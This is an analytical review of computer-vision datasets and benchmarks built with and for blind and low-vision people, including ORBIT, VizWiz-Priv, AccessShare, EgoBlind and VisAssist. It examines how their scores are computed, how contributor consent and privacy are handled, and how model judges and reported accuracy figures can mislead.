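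The remaining videos are still much closer to BLV people's lives than pictures from the web. Contributors filmed guide dog harnesses, braille displays and a device that beeps when a cup is nearly full. One filmed dog waste, which guide dog owners need to find. Massiceti and colleagues sorted the objects into groups, more than half of which contain a single item. In India, one man chose a belan, a rolling pin, because he expected an app to call it a stick.

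### Averaging by video or by user

For each test video, the researchers calculate the share of frames in which the model picks the right object. This is the frame accuracy. They then average it over all the videos of all test users:

score by video = (1/V) × Σ aᵥ,

where V is the number of videos and aᵥ is the frame accuracy of each. Another way is to average each person's videos first and then take the average of those results:

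score by user = (1/U) × Σ mᵤ,

where U is the number of users and mᵤ is the average frame accuracy for one user.

The two can be far apart when some people film more than others. Suppose there are three test users:

| User | Clutter videos | Average frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 80% |
| Ben | 2 | 40% |
| Chloe | 2 | 30% |

Averaged over videos, the score is (20 × 80 + 2 × 40 + 2 × 30) / 24 = 72.5%. Averaged over users, it is (80 + 40 + 30) / 3 = 50%. If Ana and Chloe swapped accuracies, the average over users would stay at 50%, but the average over videos would fall to 35%. The recogniser would work just as well for the three people as a group, but the person who filmed the most videos would now have the lowest accuracy.

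Massiceti and colleagues report that one ORBIT test user, P204, filmed about ten times as many clutter videos per object as the average test user, and that this probably skews the results slightly. P204 filmed nearly ten for each of at least five objects, which makes at least 49 of the 300 clutter videos in the test. P204 therefore accounts for about a sixth of the score, whereas an equal share among the 17 test users would be a seventeenth.

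Microsoft, which funded the project, says ORBIT's measures are closer to how well a recogniser would work for a single user. This is true of the test, in which the model learns each person's objects separately, but the main score is averaged across videos. Massiceti and colleagues also publish results for each user, which are more useful to somebody deciding whether to rely on such a tool. With ProtoNets, a method that assigns each frame to the object whose training examples it most resembles, accuracy on clutter videos averaged 50.34% in 2021 but was as low as 25% for some users.

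The best of the four methods in that test, FineTuner, reached 53.73% on clutter videos. Frame accuracy on clean videos was between 65% and 71%. Massiceti's guide to the project's code, *ORBIT*, lists higher scores on clutter under rules from December 2022, up to 75.38% for a version of ProtoNets. The newer models used larger images and had already been trained on other image collections, which probably explains most of the gain. The new rules also leave out frames in which the object isn't visible, but that should account for only a few points, because the object was in view about 95% of the time before the change. The guide still averages scores by video.

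Leaving out those frames is fair because a model can't recognise an object that isn't there. In daily life, though, the keys often aren't on the table, and a useful recogniser would then give no answer. An ORBIT model always has to pick one of the user's objects, so it would be wrong every time the table was empty. It would probably also mistake a partner's keys for the user's. A model could therefore score well and still send people to the wrong place whenever the object is in another room.

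### Who decides in a disability-first dataset

Theodorou and colleagues call their approach disability-first, meaning that a dataset should serve a disabled community from the start and may later prove useful to everyone. Developers usually build for the general public and adapt the result for disabled people afterwards. One argument for the disability-first approach is that the usual data doesn't prepare a model for blind people's videos. Massiceti and colleagues trained the four methods on Meta-Dataset, a standard collection of ten datasets of still images, and tested them on ORBIT's clean videos. FineTuner scored 61.01%, compared with 69.47% when trained on ORBIT, and MAML scored 42.55%, compared with 70.58%. The gap may partly come from the difference between photos and video, but it's a good reason not to rely only on pictures taken by sighted people.

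A dataset can be designed around a community's needs while researchers still make most of the decisions. Tang, Li and Wu (2026) object in *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* that projects usually treat disabled people only as a source of data and exclude them from labelling it and designing the models. They also consider fair pay and consent unsolved problems. ORBIT does better on labelling, because contributors named their own objects and the labelling company only added details such as where the object is in each frame. But the researchers set the task, decided what counted as personal information and changed the payment to a donation that several contributors didn't want.

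Kamikubo, Zeraati and colleagues criticise this checking in *AccessShare* (2024). Blind contributors are told that a video has failed, but they have no part in the decision that affects them most. In the wallet example, the server has deleted the recording by the time its owner hears about the bank card. Contributors are left out partly because the pictures are inaccessible to them. Hong, Gandhi and colleagues point out in *Blind Users Accessing Their Training Images in Teachable Object Recognizers* (2022) that these tools are designed for users who can look over the photos they provide. Kamikubo and colleagues built an interface that describes contributors' photos to them before they decide whether to share.

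The researchers can reasonably defend deleting the recording as the safe choice. ORBIT is public under a licence that allows anyone to copy it, even for commercial use, so nobody can withdraw a video once it is published. A contributor who didn't know the bank card was in the recording never agreed to publish it.

This defence is weaker when the contributor knows what is in the picture. In the Indian project, a man filmed two trophies from his workplace that showed his full name and the address. He was proud of them and submitted the videos knowingly, but the researchers blurred the details anyway. They may have been right, since a stranger could use the address to find him, but they were overruling his choice rather than correcting an accident. They could have distinguished the two cases by asking contributors whether they knew about a detail, which would have taken much less time than the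 blurring.

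## Private images: consent when the contributor cannot see the picture

The man with the trophies knew what was in his videos, but contributors often don't. Suppose a blind man photographs a tin to find out what is in it, and agrees that researchers may publish the photo. He thinks he is sharing a picture of a tin, but the photo also shows a letter with his address behind it and his daughter sitting at the end of the table. A sighted person could look through the photos before signing the consent form and would probably notice both.

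Somebody else can check a blind contributor's photo for private details, but that person may then read, for example, a letter that it shows. Software can check the photo instead, but it may miss the letter or label it "paper". Researchers have tried covering private details, replacing them with fakes, and telling contributors what their photos show. Each method affects which pictures end up in a benchmark.

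### Private content in the VizWiz photos

The best evidence of how often contributors' photos contain private content comes from photos that the VizWiz researchers kept out of their 2018 benchmark. *VizWiz-Priv* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2019) examined 13,626 of these, which either had no question or had raised privacy concerns. An in-house annotator outlined everything private in each photo, and two specialists corrected the outlines. Private content appeared in 5,537 photos, about 12% of the total when the 31,173 photos in the public benchmark are included.

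The true share is probably higher than 12%, because that figure counts none of the public photos as private and leaves out users who refused to share anything, who may have sent more sensitive pictures than the rest. What counts as private is also partly a matter of opinion. The two specialists disagreed about one in ten of the 250 photos they labelled separately.

More than half of the private areas were text, mostly on loose papers, computer screens and letters. Three quarters of the non-text areas were faces. Some of the private content was in the picture by accident, but much of it was the reason for taking the picture. Of the private photos, 1,403 came with a question. Three annotators voted on whether each question could still be answered with the private part removed, and they judged that 875 (62%) could not.

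| Private content in the photo | Questions that needed it |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy test result | 98% |
| Pill bottle or box | 83% |
| Letter | 81% |
| Credit card | 75% |
| Face | 19% |
| Number plate | 12% |
| Framed picture | 11% |

Someone who sends a photo of a pregnancy test agrees to let a stranger see it in order to learn the result, which is a much narrower permission than letting anybody download it. The app's terms said that photos might appear in public datasets, but only after the researchers had removed identifying information, so users had good reason to expect that only the people helping them would see the name on a pill bottle.

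The difference also matters for any app that warns about private content. Telling users to retake every such photo would help the man with the letter, but it would stop the other user from learning the test result. Gurari and colleagues trained models to predict from the question and the photo whether a user was asking about the private part. The models' average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks the right cases above the wrong ones, was over 60%. Models that only detected private content scored below 40%. These results were promising in 2019, but an app that relied on these models would still often give the wrong advice.

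### Cutting out the private part

To keep the promise in the app's terms, the researchers removed the private areas from the photos before publishing them. For a pill bottle, they cut out the outlined label and used software to fill the hole with invented content that matched the surroundings. A model trained on such photos might learn to recognise the filled patches rather than pill bottles, so they also cut holes of the same shapes into photos with nothing private in them.

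They then tested how well models trained on different photos could detect private content in the unmasked originals.

| Training photos | Average precision, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Public photos from Flickr and Twitter | 77.97% |
| Masked VizWiz photos, holes filled with invented content | 68.47% |
| Masked VizWiz photos, holes filled with a plain colour | 69.6% |
| Flickr and Twitter photos plus masked VizWiz photos with invented content | 80.22% |

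Training on the masked photos alone worked less well than training on strangers' pictures from social media. Training on both worked better than either alone, and came close to the 81.1% that the best model reached with the unmasked VizWiz photos. Masking therefore reduces a privacy detector's performance very little, provided that its developers can also get unmasked pictures elsewhere.

Removing the private content does much more harm to a benchmark for visual assistance. Without the label, the image can no longer be used to test whether a model can identify the pills, and the same problem affects all 875 questions that depended on the private part of an image.

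### Props instead of real documents

Gurari's team had already suggested using artificial examples for questions like these, and one way to get them is to send people fake documents. In *Safeguarding Private Visual Information*, Stangl planned to give 30 blind participants 15 props showing the kinds of information that blind people consider private. Instructions would come in braille and through a QR code. Each participant would photograph and film every prop twice, once in the foreground and once in the background. The team would then check the pictures for real private information before anyone labelled or published them.

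The result was BIV-Priv, the dataset described in *Disability-First Design and Creation of A Dataset Showing Private Visual Information* (2023). For a follow-up, *BIV-Priv-Seg* (2024), people outlined the props in 1,028 images by blind and low-vision photographers. Its 16 categories are the original 14 plus the box of a pregnancy test and a condom packet, according to the supplement to its conference version (Tseng, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). These are sensible additions, since an empty box can reveal as much as the test.

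A benchmark built with props can include a legible bank statement without exposing anyone's private information. But contributors place the props on purpose, even in the background, whereas the man with the tin had forgotten about his letter. They may also hold a fake credit card up to the camera more openly than they would their own, because showing it carries no risk. And props can't stand in for people, such as a daughter at the end of the table, although faces were the most common private object in the VizWiz photos.

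Aiming a camera without sight is still difficult, and in 19% of the outlined set the photographer missed the prop altogether. These misses were useful because they showed that the models tested in 2024 had trouble recognising when a photo contained nothing private. The models were also weak on objects that were small, inconspicuous or without text. Pregnancy tests took up only 3% of the image on average in the VizWiz photos, so a detector with these weaknesses would probably miss many of them. Users would soon lose trust in an app that missed private objects and also flagged photos that contained none.

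### What contributors say they would share

Researchers who use props don't have to ask whether people would share real private images. Kamikubo, Lee and Kacorri (2023), in *Contributing to Accessibility Datasets*, asked 13 blind people this question after they had just taken photos in their own homes. Nine were totally blind and four legally blind. The team recruited them through its own mailing list, the National Federation of the Blind and word of mouth. It paid them $15 an hour for both the photography and the interview, which lasted about an hour and three quarters.

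The participants wore smart glasses with a camera and taught a recogniser to identify six objects: three near-identical bags of snacks from the researchers and three objects they chose themselves. Each took 222 photos on average. The interview usually followed within a week, before they had any way to inspect the photos. In it, they rated how comfortable they would be sharing different kinds of data, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The table gives median ratings for data that anyone could download and for data restricted to people with an approved purpose.

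| Data | Anyone | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of objects | 4 | 7 |
| Photos of clothing | 5.5 | 6 |
| City of residence | 2 | 5 |
| Photos of medication | 3 | 4 |
| Photos at work or school with bystanders | 2 | 3 |
| Name or contact details | 1 | 1 |

Controlling access made a large difference for videos and almost none for medication. One participant would happily have shared a photo of an over-the-counter painkiller but not of a prescription, because a prescription has a name on it. A benchmark that depends on volunteers will therefore probably have few prescription labels. This is a strong reason to use props, even though they lack realism.

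Participants also cared who received the data, giving public universities and disability organisations a median rating of 6, large technology companies 4 and small start-ups 3. Many wanted to limit their photos to research or to object recognition. One pointed out that if research under such limits led to a product ready for sale, its makers would have to collect photos all over again. A possible compromise is to ask about commercial use separately, so that someone can refuse it and still agree to research.

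Most participants saw little danger. Only four named any risk before the interviewer suggested one, and ten had few or no worries about being identified. A 71-year-old man joked about a stranger learning that he had photographed crisps. But participants were judging the photos by what they had meant to photograph, and nobody had yet told them what else was in the pictures.

### Showing contributors what they photographed

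Ten of the 13 went on to the study of AccessShare, the interface that describes contributors' photos to them. Kamikubo and colleagues emailed each person a link to a web page with all their photos. Each photo had an automatic description of whether the software had detected one object, several or none, whether the picture was blurred, whether the object was cropped or too small, and whether a hand or a face was visible. A summary for each object gave the number of photos with these features. The participants then spent about an hour on a video call with a researcher, discussing the page and whether to let the team publish their photos in anonymised form.

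Two researchers also searched the photos by hand for anything that might identify someone.

| Participant | What the researchers found | At first inclined to | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Faces on the laptop screen in 46% of photos, reflections in 34% | Refuse | Share nothing |
| P2 | Faces on the laptop screen in 7% | Share | Share |
| P3 | Pictures of faces in 87% | Share | Share photos without faces |
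| P4 | Pictures of faces in 52% | Share | Share |
| P5 | A letter in 4% | Share | Share |
| P6 | Family pictures in 100% | Share | Share nothing |
| P7 | Laptop screen in 79%, own face on it in 10% | Refuse | Share nothing |
| P8 | A relative's face in 4% | Share | Share photos without faces |
| P9 | Faces on the laptop screen in 9% | Share | Share |
| P10 | Own reflection in a mirror in 59% | Share | Share some photos |

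P5 and P8 had been careful, which reduced the number of private details in their photos but did not remove the worst ones. P5 had pointed the camera at the carpet or the wall and felt sure that nobody was in the photos. That was apparently right, but some of the photos included a letter with the sender's and recipient's details, which a sharper camera would have made legible.

Four people changed their minds, and all of them became more cautious. The automatic descriptions alone don't explain this, since P3 spent at least an hour going through them and still agreed to release everything. After the researcher mentioned the faces, P3 still leaned towards sharing everything, and decided to hold some photos back only after realising that this was possible. P8 made the same choice during the call. A form with only yes or no as answers would not have given either of them this option.

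P7 refused because the descriptions were too unreliable for an informed decision. This was fair, since the software had missed the small face on the laptop in most of the photos that contained it. Several people also complained that "more than one object detected" did not identify the other object. A current vision-language model could probably identify the framed picture of two children behind the crisps. But Kamikubo and colleagues point out that this would be circular, because blind people would be relying on AI to check photos meant to correct AI's weakness on blind people's photos.

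The descriptions also made six of the ten participants reluctant to share photos that were "bad", meaning blurred, badly framed or with a hand in the way. P10 did not mind the loss of privacy in the mirror photos but held them back because of their quality. Developers need such photos because users will send similar ones. The researchers had taken the descriptions from a tool for training recognisers, where these faults do matter. An interface for deciding about privacy should probably not mention the faults, or should at least explain that blurred photos are welcome.

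Only P4 reviewed the photos with a sighted relative, and both were satisfied although half the photos showed pictures of faces. Perhaps neither minded, or the relative was too used to the pictures to notice them. Others did not want to depend on a helper, or had nobody they trusted enough. Even trained checkers disagree about what counts as private. The two researchers agreed well on whether a face was visible, but no better than chance on which blurred or cluttered scenes looked "suspicious". One also marked a flag as private because it might reveal someone's nationality, which had not occurred to the other.

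### Consent by email or in conversation

The researchers had asked for decisions by email, and only P2 and P3 replied. The three people who skipped the final call never answered. If the team had relied on email replies, the dataset would have contained photos from only two of the 13 people, including the photos with faces that P3 later withheld. Treating silence as agreement would also have added P6's family pictures.

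A conversation gave better answers, but it took more than an hour per person, on top of the time spent searching the photos. That is manageable for ten contributors but hardly possible for the thousands who used VizWiz. A quicker version might be a phone call about the photos a checker has already marked, in which the contributor could withhold any of them.

The person making that call can also influence the contributor's decision. P9 had joined to help the researchers and thought it would be foolish to refuse them the data, and some participants already knew the laboratory from earlier studies. In this case the conversations made people more careful, but a researcher short of data could easily make them less so. It would be safer if the caller had no stake in the dataset.

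P2's comments suggested another option to the researchers, which is to keep one public collection and one that only the research team can use. Contributors could then remove a photo from the public collection but leave it in the team's. This would suit the many people who trust the researchers they have met but not whoever downloads the files later.

### Glasses at home, and the people around them

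Unlike a phone camera, which somebody has to point at something, smart glasses record whatever is in front of the wearer's head, even when the wearer is attending to something else. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *From the Lab to People's Home*, sent glasses and a laptop to 12 blind people so that an experimenter, sitting in a car nearby, could watch them test phone apps at home. The glasses fully captured what participants were doing in 58.7% of the relevant video frames, compared with 3.7% for the laptop.

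The figure for the glasses was about 97% for one participant and 20% for another. People who had lost their sight later in life tended to face the phone, while those blind from birth often turned an ear towards it, which pointed the camera elsewhere. This habit must fill the recording with other parts of the room, so people blind from birth may reveal more of their homes while contributing less of the footage the researchers wanted.

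Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the glasses may record things wearers would rather not share, but they did not ask participants about this because the session already took almost two hours. In their study, as in AccessShare, a laptop running a video call stood near the participant, so people on the call could be recorded too. In AccessShare, many of the faces the checkers found were on the laptop's screen, and most of those were the researchers' own. Turning off the researchers' video would have prevented much of this.

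Some contributors protect their privacy by changing where they take pictures. Of the 13 in the 2023 study, two took their photos in the lobby of their building and one on a patio, and another considered using a white wall in future. Objects in these settings are easier to recognise than objects on a crowded kitchen table, so a benchmark made from such pictures will tend to overstate how well a model works at home.

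These precautions don't give bystanders, such as the daughter at the table, a say. *Privacy Implications of Artificial and Human Intelligence Assistive Tools* (2019) lists the faces and bodies of users and bystanders, addresses, medicine labels and credit cards among the main privacy problems in photos that blind people sent to crowdworkers. Several people interviewed by Kamikubo et al. worried about coworkers who had not agreed to appear. Participants were more divided about streets and squares, where one thought people don't expect the privacy they have at home.

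At home, a contributor can ask the family for consent beforehand, and a relative can help review the photos. In a shop or on a bus, the contributor may not know who was in view, so researchers have to blur the faces or drop the picture. Consent is even harder to get for public videos that researchers later reuse as data, because the people in them were filmed before the benchmark existed and could not have agreed to it.

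### Identification, withdrawal and company use

Removing faces and addresses does not make a contributor anonymous, because the blind community is small. The interviewers gave the example of a dataset that lists a man of about 40 with a guide dog who photographed T-shirts from particular events. Someone who knows him could identify him from those details. Two participants asked the researchers not to publish their ages or education for this reason, and another worried that future employers might discover a disability and draw conclusions from it.

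The two papers about these participants number them differently, but a reader can match most of them using just age and occupation. Researchers do need some of this information, which VizWiz lacked, but they could publish it as totals for the whole group and keep the individual records private.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts health information in a special category, which organisations may use only on specific grounds, such as the person's explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. A legible prescription in a photo would fall under this rule, and a record that someone is blind very probably would too. The GDPR also gives people rights to see their data, correct it, restrict its use and have it erased, although the right to erasure has exceptions, including some for research.

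These rights are hard to use once a dataset is public. Researchers can delete their own copy of the tin photo, but they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and removing one person's pictures from a trained model is technically difficult. None of the AccessShare participants withdrew permission after the study, but this doesn't show that they remained content, since most did not answer the first email about it. Kamikubo and colleagues leave open who should keep track of consent over the years and whether it should expire.

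Requiring people to register before downloading would help, because the researchers would at least know whom to ask to delete a photo. The interviewees also preferred this option. But somebody has to approve requests and answer emails for as long as the dataset exists, and university projects usually run out of money long before that.

Companies collect far more of these pictures than universities do. Kamikubo and colleagues cite earlier research that found Aira and Seeing AI did not make clear whether, or why, they passed users' images to third parties. Be My Eyes was one of the few services to state that it shared video streams. These terms may have changed since 2023. The two interviewees most worried about data sharing both used Be My Eyes, perhaps because they needed the help, so a service disclosing that it shares data evidently does not keep worried people away.

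Like the VizWiz users of 2011, customers who opt into a scheme such as Aira's Build AI in return for free minutes agree before the pictures exist. A company could ask again at the end of each call, when the helper can mention anything private that was in view, such as a letter on the table, and the user can decide whether to share that recording.

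## EgoBlind: everyday videos with questions checked by blind people

*EgoBlind* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 478 videos that blind people filmed of their daily lives and posted online. The videos show them cooking, travelling, meeting friends and visiting the doctor. Before that, the researchers had asked blind volunteers to film for them, as the ORBIT team did. But the researchers could reach only a few people, and the volunteers tended to ask vague questions about their surroundings just to complete the task. Filming also raised ethical and privacy concerns.

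The videos came from platforms such as Bilibili and TikTok. Xiao and colleagues cut them into clips of about 40 seconds and removed abrupt scene changes and large subtitles. The number of clips is 1,392 in the paper's abstract but 1,329 in its main text, probably because two digits were swapped. Each of the 5,311 questions is tied to a moment in a clip and has about three reference answers.

Xiao and colleagues say that all the creators gave informed consent for non-commercial research and that the work followed the standards of an institutional review board. They do not report paying the creators.

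### Who asked the questions

Only 541 of the questions, about one in ten, were spoken in the videos. The person filming was usually asking a sighted companion. Blind volunteers added about 300 more for scenes the researchers described to them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the rest, more than four fifths of the total.

The researchers showed GPT-4o frames from a clip and told it to imagine being a blind person with a camera on their chest. It produced 16,217 questions for the first version of the dataset. Sixty-three sighted volunteers cut these to 4,737 and edited most of those. They removed repeats, questions that no picture could answer, such as "How heavy is this box?", and pointless ones, such as "How do I use my white cane?"

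The published abstract of *EgoBlind* describes the questions as "directly posed or verified by the blind", but the 111 blind and low-vision volunteers rated only a 30% sample, and the researchers applied what they learned to the rest. Even counting the spoken and added questions, probably more than half of the benchmark's questions were neither posed nor checked by a blind person.

The volunteers rated how likely somebody was to ask each question in a given situation, from 0 to 5. At least ten people rated each question, and the researchers removed those that averaged below 1. This threshold is low, since a question that eight people rate 1 and two people rate 3 averages 1.4 and stays. The volunteers rated only whether a question was relevant, so calling it "verified" doesn't mean its answer is right.

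Everyone gave "Is it safe to cross the road?" the top rating of 5, and more than 60% gave the same rating to "Is this my taxi?" Most ratings were low for nearly every question set at home, because people knew where things were. Fewer than half rated questions about obstacles positively, perhaps because a white cane already detects many of them. Yet "are there any obstacles" is one of the most common question openings in the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign of what blind people want to know, but it may mostly reflect what GPT-4o predicted they would want to know.

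The volunteers came from 46 Chinese cities. Almost three quarters were men, and more than half worked in massage, a common occupation for blind people in China. Another group might have rated the questions differently, for example one with more people who had lost their sight late in life and were still learning to use a cane.

### Crossing the street

One of the questions is "Is it safe to cross the street now?" Its three reference answers are "No", "No, there are cars on both sides", and a warning that a car is about to pass, with advice to wait a little.

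Suppose the user asks this 12 seconds into the clip, and the cars are gone by second 20. A model that had watched the whole clip might reply that it is safe based on the later frames, which would be dangerous advice at second 12. Models therefore receive only frames from before the question. This also stops them from using a companion's reply, which often comes a few seconds after a spoken question.

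Earlier frames can still help. A user may ask for the escalator after the camera has turned away from it, and a model then needs the earlier frames to tell where it was. In the first version of the paper, Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 56.6% with the video up to the question and 52.4% with only the last frame. Four open models gained between one and four points from the earlier frames. These small gains suggest that one well-timed photo would be enough for most of the questions.

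Twenty-one university students wrote the reference answers. Three or four worked on each question. When GPT-4o had drafted an answer, only one of them could see it. The researchers merged similar answers and resolved contradictions.

The model judge, GPT-4o mini, then reads the question, the reference answers and a model's reply. It decides whether the reply matches any of the references in meaning:

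accuracy = (1/N) × Σ maxⱼ m(rᵢ, aᵢⱼ),

where N is the number of questions, rᵢ is the reply to question i, aᵢⱼ is one of its reference answers, and m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The maximum means that one match is enough. Here is how some invented replies to the street question would probably fare:

| Reply | Probable verdict |
|---|---|
| "No." | Correct |
| "No, wait. A bus is coming from your left." (There is no bus.) | Correct |
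| "I can't tell. Please ask somebody nearby." | Wrong |
| "Yes, the road is clear." | Wrong |

The judge cannot see the video, so it cannot tell that the bus is imaginary. In a similar example from its instructions, the reference answer is "Left front" and the judge should accept "About ten meters to your left front", although the reference gives no distance. The last two replies both score zero, even though only one of them could get somebody killed.

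This rule accepts synonyms much more readily than VizWiz's, so "pills" would match "tablets". But a single odd reference answer can also cause a bad reply to be marked correct. For "How do I turn on the stove?", one reference answer tells the user to turn the knob clockwise and another to turn the switch to the left, which normally means anticlockwise. A model could therefore give either direction and be marked correct, but a user who followed the wrong one might get no flame or release unlit gas.

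Xiao and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with human ratings on a sample of Gemini 2.0's replies. They first adjusted the judge's instructions to bring the two closer, and the first version of the paper reports 88% agreement. Agreement may be lower for other models' replies. In the final version's comparison, the judge was more lenient than people, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

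### Sixteen models and three students

The *EgoBlind* project page lists results for 16 models, from 32.9% for ShareGPT4Video to 59.3% for GPT-4o. The table shows the four best, as tested in 2025.

| Question type | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | InternVL2.5-26B | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 70.4% | 66.4% | 67.1% | 72.5% | 61.1% |
| Reading information | 87.0% | 61.2% | 57.6% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
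| Navigation | 83.1% | 52.6% | 47.7% | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Safety warnings | 91.9% | 58.8% | 57.8% | 54.1% | 65.8% |
| Social communication | 94.7% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 43.1% | 58.3% |
| Other resources | 96.6% | 62.4% | 50.3% | 53.2% | 50.9% |
| All questions | 87.4% | 59.3% | 56.0% | 55.0% | 54.5% |

"Other resources" covers questions such as whether somebody nearby could give directions. In the first version of the dataset, 46% of the questions were about reading information and 3% were about social communication, so the overall score mostly reflects reading and safety.

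LLaVA-OneVision has the best score for safety warnings but answers fewer than a third of the navigation questions correctly, so it would be a questionable choice of assistant. Its overall score doesn't show this gap. The safety scores are also less impressive than they look, because many of the safety questions need only a yes or no, and random guessing would get about half of those right.

Models sometimes failed because they took the question too literally. When a user asked "Is there a road ahead?", they tended to answer yes because a road was visible. The reference answers were no, because roadblocks, lamp posts and trees stood in the way. In another clip, a user in a car asked "Who is sitting next to me?" Nobody was, but some models invented a passenger and others named the driver. Sighted people would rarely ask this about an empty seat, so models may have learned from their questions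 that the thing asked about is usually there.

The human figure of 87.4% comes from three sighted students. It measures how often GPT-4o mini judged that their answers matched the references, which 21 other students had written. It does not measure how well a professional visual interpreter would do, or how often a blind user would have found the answers useful. It is not an upper limit either, since InternVL2.5-26B scored higher than the students on tool use, where the same action can often be described in several ways and, as with the stove, the references may be wrong.

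The students also seem to have answered an older set of questions. Their scores are exactly the same in the first version of the paper, which had a smaller test set. Their 94.7% for social communication fits 36 correct answers out of 38, while the models' newer scores for that type all fit a set of 72 questions. The 28-point gap between GPT-4o and people is therefore approximate, but it is too large for the difference in questions to explain much of it.

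Scores also depended on the wording and language of the prompt. In the first version, telling Gemini 2.0 that the user was blind raised its score from 48.8% to 56.6%. In a later test on half the questions, translating them from English into Chinese lowered GPT-4o's score from 59.4% to 55.9%. The creators filmed in China and presumably spoke Chinese, so the English scores overstate how well these models would have served them.

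### Newer scores

The "near 60%" score is GPT-4o's and is a poor guide to what a user could get today. Published scores for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find, but *EgoVITA* (2025), which trains models to plan an action and then check the plan, reports scores for some newer open models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 48.4%, InternVL-3.5-8B scored 47.8%, and the best EgoVITA model scored 51.9%.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with the higher ones for older models in the table. *EgoVITA* lists the older Qwen2.5-VL at 29.7%, compared with 45.5% on the EgoBlind page. *EgoVITA* averages the six question types equally instead of averaging all questions, but doing the same with the EgoBlind page's results gives Qwen2.5-VL 43.2%, so this explains only about two of the 16 points. The rest must come from the test set-up, such as the instructions or the number of frames. *EgoVITA*'s results can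 therefore show how much its training helped a model, but not how that model compares with GPT-4o.

*PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the reference answers, so scores on its version are not comparable with either set.

### VisAssist: short clips filmed for the purpose

*VisAssist* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses videos filmed by visually impaired volunteers, an approach Xiao and colleagues had given up on. The dataset has 13,413 clips of up to 15 seconds, about 38 hours in all. In each clip, the volunteer asks a question or makes a request aloud, such as for help finding an object or reading a label. The researchers asked for both indoor and outdoor scenes, and for tasks that touch or hearing alone could not solve.

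Volunteers could send in a recording, get immediate feedback on their filming and try again. This is closer to how people use a live assistant than a single photo is, and it probably helps explain why 90% of the clips contain the answer. In VizWiz, by comparison, most annotators found more than a quarter of the questions unanswerable. But the feedback also means that a person had coached some of the volunteers, whereas a new app user would start without that help.

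At least two annotators labelled each clip. They described only what was visible, mentioned hazards, and suggested how to film better if something was missing, for example by moving the camera left. An AI model compared their answers, and a third annotator settled any conflict. This is a sensible use of a model because it only has to detect that two texts disagree, and a person who can watch the video decides which is right. The researchers then removed clips with sensitive content and pixelated any remaining personal details.

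Gao and colleagues do not report how many volunteers took part, whether they gave consent or received payment, or whether an ethics board approved the project. The number of volunteers matters for the scores as well as for fairness. In ORBIT's test, a single contributor accounted for about a sixth of the result, and readers cannot check whether something similar happened here.

A model judge scored each reply from 0 to 5 for correctness, detail and spatial understanding. These are the average scores for four of the ten models, all without extra training, both overall and on questions that needed certain kinds of visual information.

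| Model | Overall | Colour | Text | Direction | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.30 | 3.45 | 3.37 | 2.88 | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.86 | 3.13 | 2.88 | 2.42 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 2.76 | 3.13 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 2.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.37 | 2.58 | 2.36 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

All four are weak on direction and depth, which agrees with EgoBlind's low navigation scores. A correct description of a cup is not much use to someone reaching for it unless they also know how far away it is.

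The paper's abstract also describes the models' reading as fragile, "especially for non-Latin scripts". The evidence for a difference between scripts is thin, because most of the text in the clips is Chinese and the results include no separate score for text in the Latin alphabet. Text was the hardest category for the older open models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on text than on most other categories. Gao and colleagues mention blur as another possible cause. Researchers could separate the effects of script and blur by filming the same kinds of packet with Chinese and English labels, in the same light and with the same amount of camera shake.

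This first test made little use of the annotators' filming advice, because the reference answers left it out. When the researchers trained four open models to give both answers and filming advice, all four averaged below 2 out of 5. Telling a blind person how to move the camera was evidently still difficult for these models, even after training on thousands of examples.

### Published for an audience

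Unlike VisAssist's volunteers, the people who filmed EgoBlind's videos made them for viewers, before any benchmark existed. This helps protect privacy because a creator who edits a video, perhaps with a sighted friend, has a chance to cut footage of a letter on the table before anyone else sees it. VizWiz users had no chance to remove such details first.

Xiao and colleagues were right to ask the creators separately, because letting followers watch a video doesn't give researchers permission to cut it up, attach questions to it and hand out copies. Any project that uses public videos has the same duty, including VIABench, which is partly made up of them.

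The permission covers non-commercial research. The project page repeats that limit and requires anyone who passes on the videos to include links to the originals. The links credit the creators and may bring them viewers, but they also make anonymity impossible because each one leads to the person's channel. An early version of the paper said that people would have to sign for access, but the page now links directly to the downloads.

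Research use can also be broader than a creator expects. *EgoSound* (2026) combined videos from EgoBlind and Ego4D, a large collection filmed by sighted people, to test whether models understand sound. One of its 7,315 questions is about how many people commented after hearing an alpaca hum. A creator who agreed to a test of visual assistance may not have thought about what people nearby were saying. Even for research, anyone who tests GPT-4o or Gemini on these clips has to send frames to OpenAI or Google, which are commercial companies. A consent form could ask about each of these uses separately.

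The companions, shop staff and passers-by are in a weaker position. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that these recordings capture sensitive information about bystanders. A passer-by who finds the video online can ask its creator to take it down, but is unlikely to know that it is also in a dataset.

Using public videos also affects which people and activities the benchmark covers. People with a channel are probably more confident with technology than most, and they choose outings that others will want to watch. Their videos are unlikely to show them sorting mail, although reading it is a common reason for wanting help. The spoken questions are biased too, because people mostly ask them aloud when somebody is there to answer. Someone who is alone and lost may say nothing, and would probably stop filming.

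## VIABench: annotators decide when a warning is due

In EgoBlind and VisAssist, a model speaks only after someone asks it something. VIABench, which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, also tests whether a model warns people who haven't asked, for example about a pole in their path. It has 14,526 annotations on 761 videos totalling 46.9 hours. Most of the annotations seem to concern warnings. The rest cover answers to questions and step-by-step guidance, in which the model directs the user until they finish a task, such as finding the right button in a lift.

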